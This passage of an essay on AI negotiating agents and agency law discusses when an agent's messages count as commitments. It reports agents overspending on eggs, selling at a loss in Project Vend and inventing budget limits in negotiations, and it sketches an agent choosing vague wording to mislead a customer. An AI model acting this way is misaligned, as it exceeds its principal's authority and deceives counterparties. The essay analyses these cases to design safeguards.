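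PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Meta, the software company Sierra, Walmart, Shopify and others are developing an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses. Such a standard could include a label marking each message as "firm offer", "subject to approval" or "information only". Quinn's texts about the BMW would have caused much less trouble with such a label, provided the dealership had stood by the label.

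### What developers tell their models

According to Riedl and Desai, model developers have largely settled on making models helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty here means giving accurate information, describing one's abilities correctly and expressing suitable uncertainty without misleading the user. Because the supplier is not the user, Riedl and Desai would extend honesty to include disclosure, so that an agent tells the other side that it is an AI and who it acts for.

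They also examine the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer building on the model, then the user's. In one example, a customer asks a seller's assistant about a competitor's product, and OpenAI approves of the assistant declining and offering to describe the seller's own similar products. The customer can easily tell which side such an assistant is on. That edition is almost two years old, and OpenAI's current guidance may deal with third parties differently.

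Disclosure would help the supplier decide whom to trust and whom to sue, but it would not settle whether a message is a promise. An agent that writes "Sounds reasonable" can be giving an honest opinion about a price and still leave a customer believing that he has sold his car. Guidance for negotiating agents could address this in one sentence, by telling them not to leave the other side believing in a commitment that the principal has not made.

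### Eggs, a shop and a software licence

In early 2025 a Washington Post columnist let OpenAI's shopping agent manage some errands, and it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees. Riedl and Desai list this among cases in which an agent exceeds the user's wishes. The check would probably not have prevented it. The agent presumably knew it was placing an order, but it misjudged what its user would consider a sensible price. Comparing a commitment with the agent's authority only works if the agent can work out the limits its user hasn't stated.

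Anthropic ran into the same problem in Project Vend, an experiment reported in June 2025 in which its model Claude managed a small shop. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites reports that customers persuaded Claude to sell items at a loss and that it turned down an offer at a 567% markup. With a rule against selling below cost, the check could have blocked the sales at a loss, but it would not have caught the rejected offer, because turning down an offer doesn't commit anyone to anything.

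The invented budget limits in Gervais and Nay's software licence negotiations were a different kind of error. A made-up budget isn't a promise, so a check for commitments would miss it, even though it may lead the seller to lower its price. The agent should therefore also check which facts the recipient will believe and whether the principal has supplied them.

Researchers could test the whole procedure by running the same 200 negotiations with and without it. People who do the same kind of work as the supplier would read the messages and mark the ones they took as commitments. The researchers would then count how many of those commitments exceeded the agent's authority, how many good deals the check prevented and how often it interrupted the manager. If the check cut unauthorised promises from ten to two but asked the manager 150 questions, the manager would soon stop using it.

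### Could the agent use the estimate to mislead?

An agent that can predict how a customer will read "sounds reasonable" can also choose the phrase because he will misread it. The customer stops looking for other buyers, and the dealer can insist it never accepted if it finds a cheaper car. Riedl and Desai describe a similar danger, in which a principal hides its identity, uses an agent to enter risky deals, and backs out of the ones that go badly.

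The best reply is that the estimate makes this trick riskier for the dealer. Someone who knows how the other side understands a statement generally can't hold them to a different meaning. If the log shows that the agent estimated an 81% chance that the customer would read the message as a yes and sent it anyway, the dealer will have trouble claiming it didn't expect the misunderstanding. Without the check, the dealer could at least have blamed careless wording.

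That deterrent is weak if the dealer keeps no logs or if the sums are too small to justify a lawsuit. A stronger design would have the agent say something it expects the customer to read as a promise only if it can keep that promise. The agent would then gain nothing by being deliberately vague about whether there is a deal. A dishonest deployer could remove that rule from the agent's instructions, so developers would have to train it into the model.

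The rule need not stop an agent from bargaining. A buyer may keep its maximum price secret, or write "we have other quotes" if that is true, without misleading anyone about whether it has accepted. Some contracts leave a term such as "reasonable notice" vague because both sides prefer to settle the details later. That is harmless as long as both know they have left it open.

### Would every message end in a disclaimer?

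An agent that is too cautious could become useless. If every email ends with "subject to approval", the supplier learns nothing from the phrase and has to call the manager, who bought the agent to avoid such calls. The Rational Speech Acts model gives the same result: if the agent uses the same phrase for firm and tentative replies, reading it doesn't change the recipient's estimate of which kind the reply is.

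The agent should hedge only when its authority falls short of the commitment the supplier is likely to understand. The manager has allowed $8, so at $7.90 the agent should write only "agreed, 1,000 units at $7.90". At $9 it should say what prevents it from agreeing and when the supplier will have an answer. A firm can also state a standing limit once, for example that orders above $5,000 need a signed purchase order, and leave it out of routine messages about smaller orders.

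When mistakes are small, a firm may do better to let the agent write freely and honour whatever it says. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder whose software misquoted prices. He honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent further errors. That policy is sensible when errors cost a few dollars a customer, but the owner of a small workshop could not adopt it for steel orders.

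### Recipients who read differently

No single estimate fits every recipient. Goodman and Frank report that people differ in how many steps they take when reasoning about the other person. In one complex experiment, about 15% showed signs of reasoning more deeply than the basic model assumes. An experienced supplier may take "sounds reasonable" as a bargaining move, while someone selling his only car may think he has found a buyer.

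The agent can describe several plausible suppliers and check what each would do, instead of asking for an average reading. If one in five would start cutting steel, a clearer sentence is worth writing even though the typical supplier would wait. The law asks how a reasonable person of the recipient's kind would understand the message, so the agent does not have to guard against every eccentric reading. But if it knows that this particular supplier misunderstood a similar message last month, it should take that into account.

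The supplier's reply is better evidence of how it read the message than any prediction. If the supplier replies "great, we'll start cutting this afternoon" to a message that the agent meant as tentative, the agent should write back at once that the manager has not yet approved the order. A correction does not undo an existing contract, but on Solan's view of damages it could greatly reduce what the manufacturer owes if the supplier has not yet started cutting the steel.
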